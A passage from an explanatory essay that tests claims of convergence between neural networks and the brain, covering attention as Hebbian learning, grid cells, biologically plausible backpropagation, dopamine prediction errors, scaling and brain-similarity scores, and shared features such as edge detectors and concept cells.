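Without softmax, the output is the sum of (q·k)v over all the stored pairs, where q is the query, k a key and v its value. This equals q multiplied by a single table of weights, and each new observation adds kᵀv to that table. Adding it is a form of Hebb's rule, which says that connections strengthen between neurons that are active together. Attention without softmax is therefore mathematically identical to a layer of synapses that change with every observation, as Cannell claims. This isn't true of the softmax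 version that most language models use, which has to store every key and value separately. Softmax also concentrates more of the weight on the closest match, since without it the cat would get only 4/7, or 57%, of the total.

### Transformers and the hippocampus

Whittington and colleagues used this identity to connect transformers to the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine, an existing model of the hippocampus and the neighbouring entorhinal cortex. One part of the model encodes the current location and updates that code with every step. Another part binds the location to the sensory input there by multiplying every element of one code by every element of the other. It stores the result with a Hebbian rule, so the model can later retrieve the input from the location or the location from the input. Whittington and colleagues showed that one step of this retrieval averages past memories, weighted by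 their similarity to the query, which is attention without the softmax.

They then built a transformer with the same structure. It computed its keys and queries only from location codes and its values only from observations, and it learned a rule for updating the location code after each move. After training in many environments with the same geometry, the location codes resembled the firing patterns of two kinds of entorhinal neuron, grid cells and band cells.

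The paper explicitly bases its case on the mathematical relationship rather than on these look-alike units. That relationship concerns the steps of the computation, so it is better evidence about mechanism than a fitted score. But it links a transformer to a *model* of the hippocampus, so it is evidence about the brain only to the extent that the model is accurate. Standard language models also lack the learned rule for updating location.

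*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) extends the comparison to transformers in general. It argues that their function is similar to that of the hippocampus and its neighbours, which bind items to their contexts and retrieve them from partial cues. It calls the analogy functional rather than anatomical. If it is right, Cannell's comparison of language models with the language areas of the cortex picks the wrong region. The roles differ in any case, because a transformer's keys and values disappear when the conversation ends, while the hippocampus helps to turn some experiences into memories that last for years.

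### The dispute over grid cells

A grid cell fires when an animal is at any of many places that form a hexagonal lattice across the floor. Place cells, in the hippocampus, typically fire at only one or a few places. Grid cells come in modules, and the lattices within a module have the same spacing and orientation but are shifted relative to one another. Grid cells support path integration, the process of tracking one's position by adding up one's movements. Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, cite an experiment in which removing one type of receptor from mice disrupted their grid cells but left other spatial cells intact, and the mice got worse at path integration.

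In 2018 Andrea Banino and colleagues reported that grid-like patterns "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate". This looked like excellent evidence of convergence, because they hadn't explicitly trained the network to produce hexagonal patterns.

For *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete trained more than 11,000 networks to test the claim. Most learned to locate a simulated animal to within 10 cm in an arena 2.2 m wide. Few developed even one unit that might count as a grid cell, although the researchers had concentrated on settings that had produced grid cells before.

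Whether grids appeared depended on the form in which the networks had to output the position. Grids appeared when each simulated place cell had a peak of activity surrounded by a ring of inhibition, which real place cells lack, but not when the output was a pair of coordinates or a set of simulated place cells with simple peaks. The width of the peak, which the programmer chose, also set the spacing of the grid. The networks almost always learned a single grid module, whereas animals have several.

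Ben Sorscher and colleagues had themselves criticised the 2018 result in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2023). They found that the 2018 network's units were no more grid-like than smoothed noise, and that the network lost track of the simulated animal's position once it went beyond the walls of the training arena. They also explained why hexagonal patterns emerge. The activity of place cells with inhibitory rings varies across space mostly at one frequency, so a network can reproduce it efficiently with waves of that frequency. If the network's units can't have negative activations, the best combination is three waves at 60 degrees to one another, which make a hexagonal lattice.

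Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022) replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* that this theory had already predicted which of the 11,000 networks would fail. They wrote that hexagonal grids appear "precisely when prior theory predicts they should". Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) countered in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* that the theory explains the effect of the chosen targets, not path integration, because the same targets produce grids in networks that receive no information about movement.

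Sorscher's group may be right about when hexagonal firing patterns appear, but the reply is decisive on whether the networks and the brain converge. Training on path integration alone did not lead these networks to the brain's solution, and researchers who had never heard of grid cells would have had little reason to choose the training targets that did.

Dorrell and Whittington do not think the need for special settings invalidates these models, because the brain might use those settings. They have since found that networks learn realistic grid-cell modules when they have to path-integrate, keep positions distinguishable, and keep their activity low and never negative. Schaeffer later helped to train networks that learned several modules. There is now a reasonable explanation of why a brain would have grid cells, although researchers reached it after a decade of argument and knew what answer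 they were looking for.

Yet the networks seem to use their grid cells differently. In the brain, a grid cell excites partner cells that fire at the same places but only when the animal moves in a particular direction. These partners excite the grid cell whose lattice lies one step further in that direction, so activity shifts from cell to cell as the animal moves. Estimates of the connections between real neurons fit this scheme. In standard recurrent networks, units with striped firing patterns track movement along separate directions, and the network can path-integrate without its grid units. Damaging the grid cells therefore harms the mouse but not the network. Dorrell and Whittington conclude that the mechanisms appear to be fundamentally different.

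### Could the cortex use backpropagation?

Networks and brains might still *acquire* their abilities in the same way. A tiny network shows what backpropagation needs. It has one input, one hidden unit and one output, with no thresholds. The input is 1 and the first weight is 2, so the hidden unit's activation is 2. The second weight is 3, so the output is 6, but the right answer is 5.

1. The output is too high by 1, so the error is 1.
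2. The second weight's share of the blame is the error times the hidden unit's activation, 1 × 2 = 2.
3. The hidden unit's share is the error times the second weight, 1 × 3 = 3.
4. The first weight's share is the hidden unit's blame times the input, 3 × 1 = 3.
5. Each weight moves a little in the opposite direction. With steps of one hundredth of the blame, the weights become 1.97 and 2.98, and the output falls to 5.87.

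The third step is difficult for a brain because it uses the strength of a later connection to work out the hidden unit's share of the error. *Thalamocortical contribution to flexible learning in neural systems* explains that basic backpropagation requires backward connections that mirror the forward ones, and nobody knows how two separate sets of synapses could stay matched. *Grand Challenge at the Frontiers of Synaptic Neuroscience* notes that signals presumably can't run backwards across the synapses themselves. Backpropagation also alternates between using the network and correcting it, while a brain has to keep working as it learns.

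The first obstacle was less serious than it looked. In *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016) sent errors back through fixed random weights, and the networks still learned. In the tiny network, a backward weight of 0.5 instead of 3 would send the hidden unit a smaller error signal but still change the first weight in the right direction. A negative backward weight would change it in the wrong direction at first, but the forward weights tend to align with the backward ones during training. However, Sergey Bartunov and colleagues found in 2018 that the method did far worse than backpropagation on ImageNet.

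Other proposals address the conflict between processing input and learning. Pyramidal neurons receive much of their feedback on apical dendrites, far from the cell body, so a neuron might keep its teaching signal physically separate from its ordinary input. *Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites* describes a simulated network that learns this way. In a later version by Alexandre Payeur and colleagues, bursts of spikes guide synaptic changes. In predictive coding, each layer predicts its input and learns from its own errors, whereas backpropagation, as Ohmae and Ohmae point out, produces errors only at the last layer and sends them to all the others.

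As of 2021, most of these ideas had no experimental confirmation. Some of the most direct evidence since then comes from *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*. Mice learned to turn a striped pattern on a screen by raising the activity of a few chosen neurons and lowering that of a few others. Signals in the apical dendrites carried information about reward and error, and their sign depended on which group the neuron belonged to. Disrupting these signals impaired learning. The cortex therefore seems able to send different instructive signals to individual neurons, as backpropagation does, rather than one signal of success or failure to all of them.

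But many learning rules give individual instructions, including some that work quite differently from backpropagation. Yuhang Song and colleagues argued in 2024 that the brain first settles into the activity it should have had and only then adjusts its synapses, and that this matches animal and human learning better than backpropagation does. The brain and deep networks may still share a learning rule in broad outline, but the details are unproven. Leutenegger's comparison of learning rules suggested that whether they share one matters less for the other grades of resemblance.

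### Training data

Children learn language from far fewer words than language models do. Alex Warstadt and colleagues, who launched the BabyLM Challenge competition in 2023, estimate that a child encounters at most about 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained its 2024 language model, Llama 3, on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which is over 100,000 times as much.

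The comparison somewhat overstates the child's advantage, since children also see, touch and act, and evolution has prepared their brains. The BabyLM entries showed that language models can also learn a good deal of English grammar from 100 million words. Eghbal Hosseini and colleagues found in 2024 that a GPT-2 model trained on that amount predicted fMRI responses to sentences about as well as one trained on much more. However, they used the passage recordings in which neighbouring sentences can inflate scores.

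The data gap between networks and children is therefore weak evidence that they hold different information, but stronger evidence that they learn differently, because a child either gets more out of each example or starts with better assumptions.

### Dopamine and temporal-difference learning

The best evidence for a shared mechanism comes from reward. Temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton set out in 1988, trains a system to predict future reward. At each moment it computes an error,

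δ = r + γV(next) − V(now),

where r is the reward just received, V is the reward that the system expects from a given situation onwards, and γ is a number up to 1 that discounts later rewards. The system then raises or lowers V(now) by a fraction of δ.

Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable times and juice worth 1 always follows. Let γ be 1 and the fraction be one half.

| Trial | Error at the light | Error at the juice | Expectation after the trial |
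|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| After long training | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Juice withheld after long training | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |

Wolfram Schultz had recorded this pattern from dopamine neurons in the midbrains of monkeys. The neurons fired in response to unexpected juice. Once a monkey had learned that a signal predicted juice, they fired at the signal instead, and their firing dipped when expected juice failed to arrive. Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague made the connection in a 1997 paper. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues added causal evidence. They stimulated rats' dopamine neurons as an expected reward arrived, and the rats learned about a cue they would normally have ignored.

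This is a different kind of evidence from an encoding score. The equation existed before anyone looked for it in dopamine neurons, and it predicts when firing should rise, stay level or fall. Researchers could compare the algorithm with the recordings without fitting a regression with thousands of adjustable weights, so a wrong algorithm would probably have failed. The algorithm was not completely independent of biology. The Transmitter lists reinforcement learning among the methods that neuroscience inspired, and Sutton's work drew on psychologists' theories of how animals learn, though those theories did not come from dopamine recordings.

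The same thing happened with a newer algorithm, distributional reinforcement learning. Its units learn different predictions for the same situation because some give more weight to good surprises and others to bad ones. If a reward is equally likely to be 0 or 10, a balanced unit settles at 5. A unit that gives good surprises three times as much weight settles at 7.5, where the weighted good surprise, 3 × (10 − 7.5), equals the bad surprise of 7.5. A unit with the opposite bias settles at 2.5. A reward of 6 would then be higher than two of the units predicted and lower than the optimistic unit predicted.

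AI researchers developed this method in 2017 to improve game-playing programs. In 2020 Will Dabney and colleagues looked for it in recordings of dopamine neurons from mice that had received drops of liquid in seven sizes. The neurons responded to small drops with a dip in activity and to large drops with a burst, but the size at which they switched varied from neuron to neuron. Neurons that switched at larger sizes also responded more strongly to good surprises, as the algorithm predicts. The team could reconstruct the approximate range of rewards from the neurons' activity. In 2025 Adam Lowet and colleagues reported further support from the striatum, a major target of dopamine neurons, where different types of cell seemed to represent the upper and lower ends of the range.

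Researchers have challenged both versions. Heiko Schütt and colleagues showed in 2024 that much of the variety among dopamine neurons would also arise if the neurons were using a limited range of firing rates efficiently. Huijeong Jeong and colleagues argued in 2022 that dopamine prompts the animal to look back from a meaningful event to its likely causes, rather than signalling prediction errors. In several experiments designed to separate the two theories, dopamine release in mice matched their theory's predictions. Lechen Qian and colleagues replied in 2025 that temporal-difference learning can explain such results if modellers make realistic assumptions about what the animal knows between events. They may well be right, but a good fit is weaker evidence when modellers have more freedom to choose those assumptions.

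Even if the temporal-difference account is correct despite these challenges, it links the midbrain and basal ganglia to a family of reward-driven algorithms. It provides no evidence that a network trained to predict text learns as the cortex does.

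## Do larger and more capable models resemble the brain more closely?

Cannell claims that networks are becoming *increasingly* accurate equivalents of brain modules. This could mean that networks become more like the brain as they are trained for longer, as they gain parameters (adjustable weights), or as they score better on tests, by whatever means. A new generation of AI models usually combines all three changes, so comparing an old model with a new one can't show which change made the new one more like the brain, if any did.

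### Why networks might converge

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) gives a general reason to expect a growing resemblance. A photograph of a swan on a lake and the sentence "a swan crossed the lake" are both partial records of the same kind of event. A network trained on enough photographs and one trained on enough text should therefore end up representing the same underlying world. The name refers to Plato, who thought that what people perceive are imperfect copies of ideal forms.

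The hypothesis has a mathematical version, based on how often events occur together. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), which rejects the idea, sets it out. For two events a and b, the quantity that matters is

log [P(a, b) ÷ (P(a) × P(b))].

If 1% of scenes contain a swan and 5% contain a lake, both would appear in 0.05% of scenes by chance. If both actually appear in 0.4%, that is 8 times the chance rate, and the base-2 logarithm of 8 is 3. In an ideal network, multiplying the codes for "swan" and "lake" number by number and adding the products would give 3, whether the network had learned from pictures or text.

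Larger networks should get closer to this ideal because they can represent more of the world's structure, and because the more tasks a network must perform, the fewer representations work for all of them. Huh and colleagues found that as vision and language models grow, they increasingly represent the same items as similar.

They mention brains only briefly. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains that, under the hypothesis, if brains have arrived at the same representation, whatever pushes models towards it should also improve their match with the brain.

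### Training a language model for longer

*From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025), the paper that prompted Rorvig's article, is the most thorough test of this for language. It tested eight Pythia language models with between 14 million and 6.9 billion parameters, all trained on the same text of about 300 billion tokens. Pythia's developers published copies of each model saved throughout training, and the study used 34 copies of each, from the untrained network to the finished one.

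In each copy, they used a localizer to find the 128 units that responded most selectively to language. They used those units to predict five sets of brain recordings: the three from Schrimpf's 2021 study, the responses to Tuckute's 1,000 sentences, and recordings of people listening to stories. They kept whole topics or stretches of story out of the training data to avoid the problem of neighbouring sentences. Doing so halved the trained models' raw scores on the short passages.

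The models' match with the language network hardly changed over the first 128 million training tokens, then rose sharply and peaked at about 2 to 8 billion tokens, less than 3% of the way through training. After that it stayed level or declined, even as the models kept learning facts and getting better at reasoning. Small and large models followed nearly the same path.

SmolLM2, a 360-million-parameter model from another family, gave a similar result. Its average score was 0.50 after 250 billion tokens and 0.54 after 4 trillion, and it fluctuated between 0.47 and 0.54 over that period.

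The scores behind these averages differ widely between datasets. At the end of training, SmolLM2 scored 1.05 on the passages, slightly above the noise ceiling, but only 0.05 on one of the two sets of stories. The ceilings that AlKhamissi and colleagues estimated for the two passage experiments were very low, at 0.09 and 0.14, whereas Parra used 0.32 for recordings from the same source. The passages may therefore leave little room for a better model to score higher. But SmolLM2's scores didn't climb on the stories either, where there was plenty of room.

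Untrained Pythia models reached about half the score of trained ones. To find out why, the researchers compared several untrained designs. Those that combined information from all the words in a sentence, even by averaging, did better than those that used only the last word. Designs that used attention and encoded each word's position did best. This fits the earlier finding that sentence length and word position explain nearly all the brain activity that an untrained GPT2-XL can predict. If the same is true here, much of the trained models' score doesn't come from what they learned.

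### Grammar, knowledge and prediction

AlKhamissi and colleagues also tested what the models were learning when their brain scores rose. They tested grammar with pairs of sentences such as "the keys to the cabinet are here" and "the keys to the cabinet is here", checking which one the model assigned a higher probability. Other tests covered science questions, social situations and physical common sense.

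Scores on the grammar tests rose early and then levelled off, much as the brain scores did, while scores on the other tests kept improving. The researchers conclude that the language network mainly encodes linguistic form rather than knowledge of the world. This agrees with the evidence from aphasia.

The evidence that grammar causes the match is weaker. Any two abilities that develop early and then level off will be correlated, and a model probably learns the meanings of common words early too. Carina Kauf and colleagues concluded in 2023 that word meanings, not syntax, contribute most to the match between models and the language network. Comparing the brain scores with scores on a vocabulary test might help settle this.

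Up to about 2 billion training tokens, models that predicted text better also matched the brain better, but the link then faded. A similar pattern appeared with the reading times of 180 people, who tend to slow down at unexpected words. Early in training, the models' match with reading times improved together with their match with the brain. Later the two were no longer correlated, and in the larger models the correlation became negative.

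One likely reason is that language models are now better than people at predicting the next word, and further improvement can make them worse models of human readers. For example, a model that has memorised a rare phrase can predict an ending that would surprise a person reading it for the first time.

### Larger language models

When AlKhamissi and colleagues compared the fully trained Pythia models, size did not predict how well they matched the brain. The average score even dropped between the 1-billion-parameter and 6.9-billion-parameter models. These results contradict earlier reports, mainly because the comparison used the same number of units from every model.

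Larger models usually have wider layers. In OPT, a family of language models from Meta, a layer has 768 units in the smallest model and 12,288 in the largest, so a regression that can use every unit has 16 times as many predictors in the largest model. As with the high-dimensional vision layers, that alone could raise the score without making the model more like the brain. Taking 128 units from every model removes this advantage. Using 1,024 or 4,096 instead hardly changed the models' ranking.

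This control may be somewhat unfair to large models, because 128 units are a much smaller share of their total. If a large model spreads the same information over more units, a fixed sample will capture less of it. Nastase's worry about localizers also applies here, since the most selective units may not be the most informative.

Without this control, larger models do better. *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI* (Antonello, Vaidya and Huth, 2023) used existing fMRI recordings of three people who had each listened to about 20 hours of podcast stories. Increasing model size from 125 million to 30 billion parameters raised the average correlation between predicted and actual brain activity by about 15%. Across the OPT family, each tenfold increase in size added about 4.4%, while a tenfold increase in the number of stories used to fit the regression added 122%. A higher correlation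 can therefore be due more to the amount of brain data than to the model.

The gains stopped at about 30 billion parameters, and the regression is a plausible cause. The researchers gave it four time-shifted copies of each unit's activity to allow for the slow blood-oxygen signal. This produced 28,672 inputs for the 30-billion-parameter model, fewer than the roughly 33,000 time points in the recordings, but 36,864 for the next larger model. With more inputs than time points, the regression has too little data to set its weights reliably, so the score can stop rising even if the model has become more brain-like.

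Extra width can therefore raise a score by offering more features or lower it by making the regression harder to fit. Antonello and colleagues measured the combined result of these two effects and any real change in resemblance.

The two studies also test slightly different things. A regression on a full layer tests whether a larger model contains more of the information in the brain, while a regression on a fixed number of language-selective units tests whether the part of the model that handles language has become more like the language network. The second test is more relevant to Cannell's claim, which is about functional equivalents of brain modules, and it showed no gain from size.

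### More accurate vision networks

ImageNet accuracy once seemed a good guide to how closely a vision network resembled the brain. Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, found that this no longer held. They compared 135 networks with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex (IT) of two macaques. The most accurate networks predicted the neurons' responses less well than some less accurate ones. A small network with 74.3% accuracy predicted them as well as a much larger one with 84.9%. Newer designs, more training images and training without labels did not solve the problem.

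The recordings covered only 14 images per monkey and 95 neurons, all in areas that respond strongly to faces. They would be weak evidence by themselves, but the researchers had found the same pattern in three standard IT datasets on Brain-Score.

Linsley and colleagues (2025) put the turning point on Brain-Score at about 70% accuracy, where the best networks explained around half the variance in IT responses. They describe a trend in the *best* brain scores that networks reach at each level of accuracy. EVA-02, a 2023 network that is more accurate than humans, matched IT no better than a small network from 2019.

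They then split several hundred networks into a less accurate group and a more accurate group. In the less accurate group, networks that were more accurate or trained on more data tended to match IT better. In the more accurate group, none of the properties they measured, including the number of parameters, the number of layers and the type of design, explained why some networks matched IT better than others.

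The most accurate networks seem to rely on the wrong parts of a picture. In an online game, people marked the areas that helped them recognise an object, and researchers compared these with the areas that most affected each network's decision. As networks became more accurate, their agreement with people rose and then fell sharply. Some of the best networks used backgrounds, and even watermarks, to identify objects in photographs.

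Researchers can partly correct this decline. In the 2023 study, they trained six networks with an added penalty for relying on different parts of the image than people did. These networks predicted IT significantly better than the best ordinary ones while still recognising objects well. Since the researchers changed the training rather than the architecture, the decline isn't an inevitable result of accuracy. But reversing it took human data, because improving performance was no longer enough to make networks more like the brain.

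Comparisons of networks that other people built leave many differences uncontrolled, so Abdulkadir Gokce and Martin Schrimpf trained their own for *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024). As they scaled up the networks and the training data, the match with neurons in the visual cortex levelled off, while the match with human behaviour continued to improve. The neural match did not decline, which suggests that some of the decline in other studies comes from how engineers built the most accurate networks rather than from scale itself.

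### Larger vision networks and longer training

In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) trained versions of DINOv3, a vision transformer that learns from unlabelled images, and varied model size, length of training and type of image separately. They compared the models with fMRI recordings from eight people and magnetoencephalography recordings from four. All three factors affected how closely the models matched the brain recordings.

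Size had a consistent but small effect:

| Version | Parameters | Average correlation with fMRI |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 21 million | 0.096 |
| Base | 86 million | 0.101 |
| Large | 300 million | 0.105 |
| Giant | 1.1 billion | 0.107 |

A fiftyfold increase in parameters improved the score by about 11%, or roughly 6% for each tenfold increase, which is close to the figure for OPT. Most of the gain was in frontal regions, with little in V1 and V2. Some of the gain may come from the wider layers of the larger networks, because the regression didn't use the same number of units from each model.

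Training had a much larger effect. In the biggest version, with 7 billion parameters, the average correlation tripled from 0.03 to 0.09. The network was the same size throughout, so extra units can't explain the increase. It reached half its final score after about 2% of training, but the timing differed between regions. The match with V1 and V2 came early, while the match with the prefrontal cortex took much longer. The further a region lay from V1, the later the network reached half its final score there (r = 0.91).

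The researchers tested the effect of the images by training three identical networks on 10 million pictures each, one on ordinary photographs, one on satellite images and one on microscope images of cells. All three became more brain-like, but the one trained on ordinary photographs matched the brain best, even in V1. Scale therefore helps more when the data resemble what people see. This fits the result from the online game, in which networks trained on internet images learned to use clues that people ignore.

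### A comparison of 630 networks

*Alignment between Brains and AI* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest claim that better models are more brain-like. The researchers used centred kernel alignment (CKA) to compare 594 vision models and 36 language models with fMRI data from four people. Models that did better on standard tests also tended to match the brain better, with a correlation of 0.89 for language models and 0.53 for vision models. The researchers call this convergent evolution, like the separate evolution of similar eyes in octopuses and vertebrates.

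The result for language models is less relevant to the brain's language network than it appears, because the people in the scanner were looking at photographs, while the models received captions of those photographs inside an instruction to consider the image described. A high score therefore means that a model's representation of a caption resembles a person's brain response to the photograph. More capable models may be better at inferring a whole scene from a short caption. This is a real form of convergence, but it is different from processing language as the brain does.

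CKA is also a questionable choice for language models. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that on their language recordings, it gave similar scores whether a model had processed the real sentences or random tokens, and gave untrained models higher scores than trained ones. Their recordings were different from those used to find the correlation of 0.89, so this doesn't refute that result, but it is a good reason to repeat the analysis with another measure.

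Shen and colleagues also report that brain scores rose before test scores during training, and suggest that brain-like representations may be a necessary step towards high performance. The order doesn't establish this, because a test that counts only right answers can stay near chance while a model steadily improves. The score rises only once the model rates the right answer above the wrong ones. The brain score has no such threshold, so it would rise first even if brain-like representations had no influence on performance.

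They did find that the models' overall match with the brain was stable after about 10% of training. The other Pythia study also found an early plateau in the same models, using different recordings and measures.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the range of models compared. When a comparison includes many weak networks, those that perform better usually match the brain better, as in the original study by Yamins and colleagues. The correlation can be positive across hundreds of networks even if the match gets worse among the best performers. Shen and colleagues looked at the trend across all their models and reported convergence, while Linsley's group looked at the best scores for each level of accuracy and reported divergence. Both can be right, even though they took most of their vision models from the same public library.

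The two studies also measured different things. Linsley's group fitted regressions to individual neurons in macaque IT, while Shen's group compared patterns of similarity across the human cortex. A network could come to group swans, ducks and boats more like the cortex does while getting worse at predicting neurons in one area.

Scale may also keep improving the match in some brain regions after it has stopped helping in others. The match seems to plateau quickly in the language network and early visual areas. Raugel and colleagues found that model size and training helped more in frontal areas. Antonello and colleagues found that their best OPT model was close to the noise ceiling in the precuneus but well below it in the angular gyrus, a region involved in meaning. IT is an exception to the pattern of higher regions benefiting more, although the evidence there comes from monkeys.

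Cannell's premise holds best early in a network's development. Training makes a random network resemble the brain much more closely, and moderately good networks generally match it better than poor ones. After that, a tenfold increase in size added only about 4% to the brain-similarity score for OPT and 6% for DINOv3, and some of that may come from the wider layers. Speech models gained more. Antonello and colleagues found that the score rose by about 32% for each tenfold increase in the size of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. They caution that this exaggerates the difference, because the smallest versions of Whisper are tiny and start from a low score.

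### What the plateaus mean for the Platonic hypothesis

The plateau in the language network is only a minor problem for Huh and colleagues' hypothesis. A model that learns more chemistry may represent the world more completely without becoming more like a brain region that doesn't store knowledge of chemistry. Researchers would need to look for further convergence in other regions. AlKhamissi and colleagues wanted to do this but found that the texts in public datasets don't reliably engage those regions, so people's responses differ too much to test a model against.

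The decline in vision is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis, because the networks were still getting better at recognising objects, the job that IT supports. The hypothesis could still hold if networks are converging on an ideal representation that the brain doesn't share. A primate has limited neurons and needs to recognise only what matters to it, whereas a large network can use any regularity in billions of photographs. As networks improved, they might become more like the brain at first and then less like it, while continuing to converge with one another. Cannell's "increasingly" would then be true only up to a point.

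The evidence that networks converge with one another is also in dispute. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that the link between performance and similarity appears with only one measure, nearest-neighbour overlap. This measure takes an item, such as a picture of a swan, lists the items closest to it in each network, and counts how many appear on both lists. If six of the ten nearest neighbours are the same, the overlap is 60%. Two networks can have the same close neighbours for a swan but differ in how they relate swans to bridges or violins.

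*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger et al., 2026) challenges the measurements of convergence. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), this work suggests that some of the apparent convergence may reflect the growing number of chance correlations rather than a shared picture of reality. A similar concern led AlKhamissi's team to use 128 units from every model.

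### The models of 2026

None of these brain comparisons includes a 2026 frontier model. The largest language model in them is the 175-billion-parameter OPT, from 2022, and the Pythia models are far smaller. Researchers need a network's activations to build an encoding model, and companies generally don't release these for their most advanced systems, so those outside the companies have to work with open models.

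Extending the trends to today's systems is also risky because developers now do a lot of further training after a model has learned to predict text, and this can make the model match the brain better or worse. Shen and colleagues found that one further-trained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 matched the brain better than the original model did, while a further-trained version of Google's Gemma 2 matched it less well than its original.

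## Has interpretability found the same features in networks and brains?

Interpretability researchers try to explain how a network produces its activity, which a brain score doesn't show. They look for features, which are properties of the input that a network represents, and circuits, which are connected units that compute one feature from others. They test their explanations by changing the network, for example by switching off a few units and checking whether the output changes as expected. They have traced circuits that repeat a name from earlier in a text, track what a character in a story believes, or add two numbers.

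A proposed circuit describes the steps of a computation, so it can provide evidence about mechanism. But the comparison with brains is uneven, because researchers can read every weight in an open network but have mapped only a tiny share of the connections in any mammal's cortex.

### Edges and boundaries

The oldest match is the edge detector. Suppose a unit takes in the brightness of eight pixels, each 1 if bright and 0 if dark, and gives the four on the left a weight of 1 and the four on the right a weight of −1. An evenly bright patch gives 4 − 4 = 0, while a patch that is bright on the left and dark on the right gives 4. Units like this appear in the first layer of almost every image recogniser. Simple cells in V1 behave similarly. *Structured random receptive fields enable informative sensory encodings* describes how light on some parts of a simple cell's field raises its response while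 light on other parts lowers it. Researchers often model both the cells and the units with Gabor functions, which describe a few stripes that fade with distance from the centre.

This is a good case for a shared mechanism in at least one step, because a weighted sum followed by a threshold describes both fairly well. But it is weak evidence of any deeper similarity. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field showed that a program learns similar filters when it is trained only to describe patches of natural photographs with as few active elements as possible. That supports Cannell's view that efficiency pushes different systems towards the same design, though a task this simple may have few good alternatives.

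A less obvious feature is therefore a better test. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes a family of units in image recognisers that respond to fine detail on one side and a coarse or smooth pattern on the other. Such a change often marks the edge of an object, such as where a sharply focused bird meets a blurred background. Few people would have thought to design a unit like this, whereas curve detectors were already known from animal brains.

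Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, found something similar in mice while studying the more general question of how much an image can change before a neuron stops responding to it. They recorded from thousands of V1 neurons while awake mice viewed 5,100 photographs, and overnight they trained a network to predict each neuron's responses. For each chosen neuron, they used the network to make 20 images that differed from one another as much as possible but were still predicted to produce at least 85% of the response to the neuron's best image. The next day they showed these images to the same neurons. In 500 neurons from eight mice, the images produced on average 75% of the response to the best image.

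For many neurons, the 20 images had the same two-part structure. One part of the neuron's field always contained the same pattern, while the other could contain almost any piece of a particular texture. To check this, the researchers made new images with this structure, which produced 86% of the response to the original 20. Images that filled the whole field with texture produced only 31%. In about three quarters of the neurons, the neuron preferred finer detail in the texture part than in the fixed part. Andreas Tolias, one of the researchers, said in a University of Göttingen press release that animals need such differences to separate an object from its background.

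The match is more impressive because neither group fitted one system to the other. But Ding and colleagues drew the parallel only when discussing their results, and they compared the neurons with simulated simple and complex cells rather than with units from an image recogniser. Their evidence about boundaries is also less direct than their evidence about the two-part structure, because the finding that 99.1% of neurons preferred images with a boundary comes from the predictive network's responses, not from the mice. Tolerance for shifted texture in one half of the field also isn't part of the definition of a high-low frequency detector.

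The team also studied wiring, using a dataset that combines recordings with electron-microscope maps of synapses. They looked at 19 neurons and 570 neurons that received signals from them. The receiving neurons tended to tolerate more variation in the image than the senders. The increase averaged 0.16 on the team's index, compared with 0.14 for pairs of neurons that ran close together without connecting. Networks also build tolerant features from less tolerant ones, but they do so from one layer to the next, whereas these connections ran sideways within the same layers of V1. The data don't show how a two-part neuron gets its two parts. The networks and the mice seem to share a feature, but it isn't yet known whether they share the circuit behind it.

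### Units that respond to a person's picture and name

The most famous match involves concepts. In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded from single neurons in epilepsy patients. One neuron responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, including some of her dressed as Catwoman, to a drawing of her, and to her written name. Neuroscientists call such neurons concept cells and find them in the hippocampus and surrounding areas.

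In 2021 Gabriel Goh and colleagues found similar units in CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. One responded to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and the word "spider". Earlier image-recognition networks had units for faces or dogs, but a unit that responded to a photograph, a drawing and a name was new.

Single units in CLIP and single neurons in the brain respond to remarkably similar things. A simple explanation is that CLIP was trained to give matching codes to a picture of Spider-Man and a caption with his name. People also have to connect faces with names, so this explanation doesn't undermine the resemblance. But CLIP seems to combine pictures and words differently from people. When the researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod, whereas a person would read the label and still see an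 apple.

Concept cells also have a role in memory that CLIP's units lack. Hagar Gelbard-Sagiv and colleagues found in 2008 that cells that had responded to a film clip fired again just before patients reported remembering it. In 2015, Matias Ison and colleagues taught patients to associate a person with a place, and some cells that had responded only to the person began responding to the place within a few trials. CLIP's weights, by contrast, don't change after training. The evidence therefore suggests that concept cells and CLIP's units represent the same information but play different roles.

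Sampling also limits the evidence from both brains and networks. A patient usually sees only about a hundred pictures, so a neuron that responds to one person might also respond to many things the patient wasn't shown. Researchers can test a unit of CLIP on millions of images, but they can also choose the most striking examples from thousands of units.

### Repeating a pattern and recalling an episode

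Attention heads, the separate lookup operations inside a transformer's layers, can be compared with human recall. If a text mentions "Captain Okafor" and the word "Captain" appears again later, a type of attention head called an induction head finds the earlier "Captain", looks up the word that followed it, and makes "Okafor" more likely as the next word. This helps a language model learn from examples in its prompt without changing its weights.

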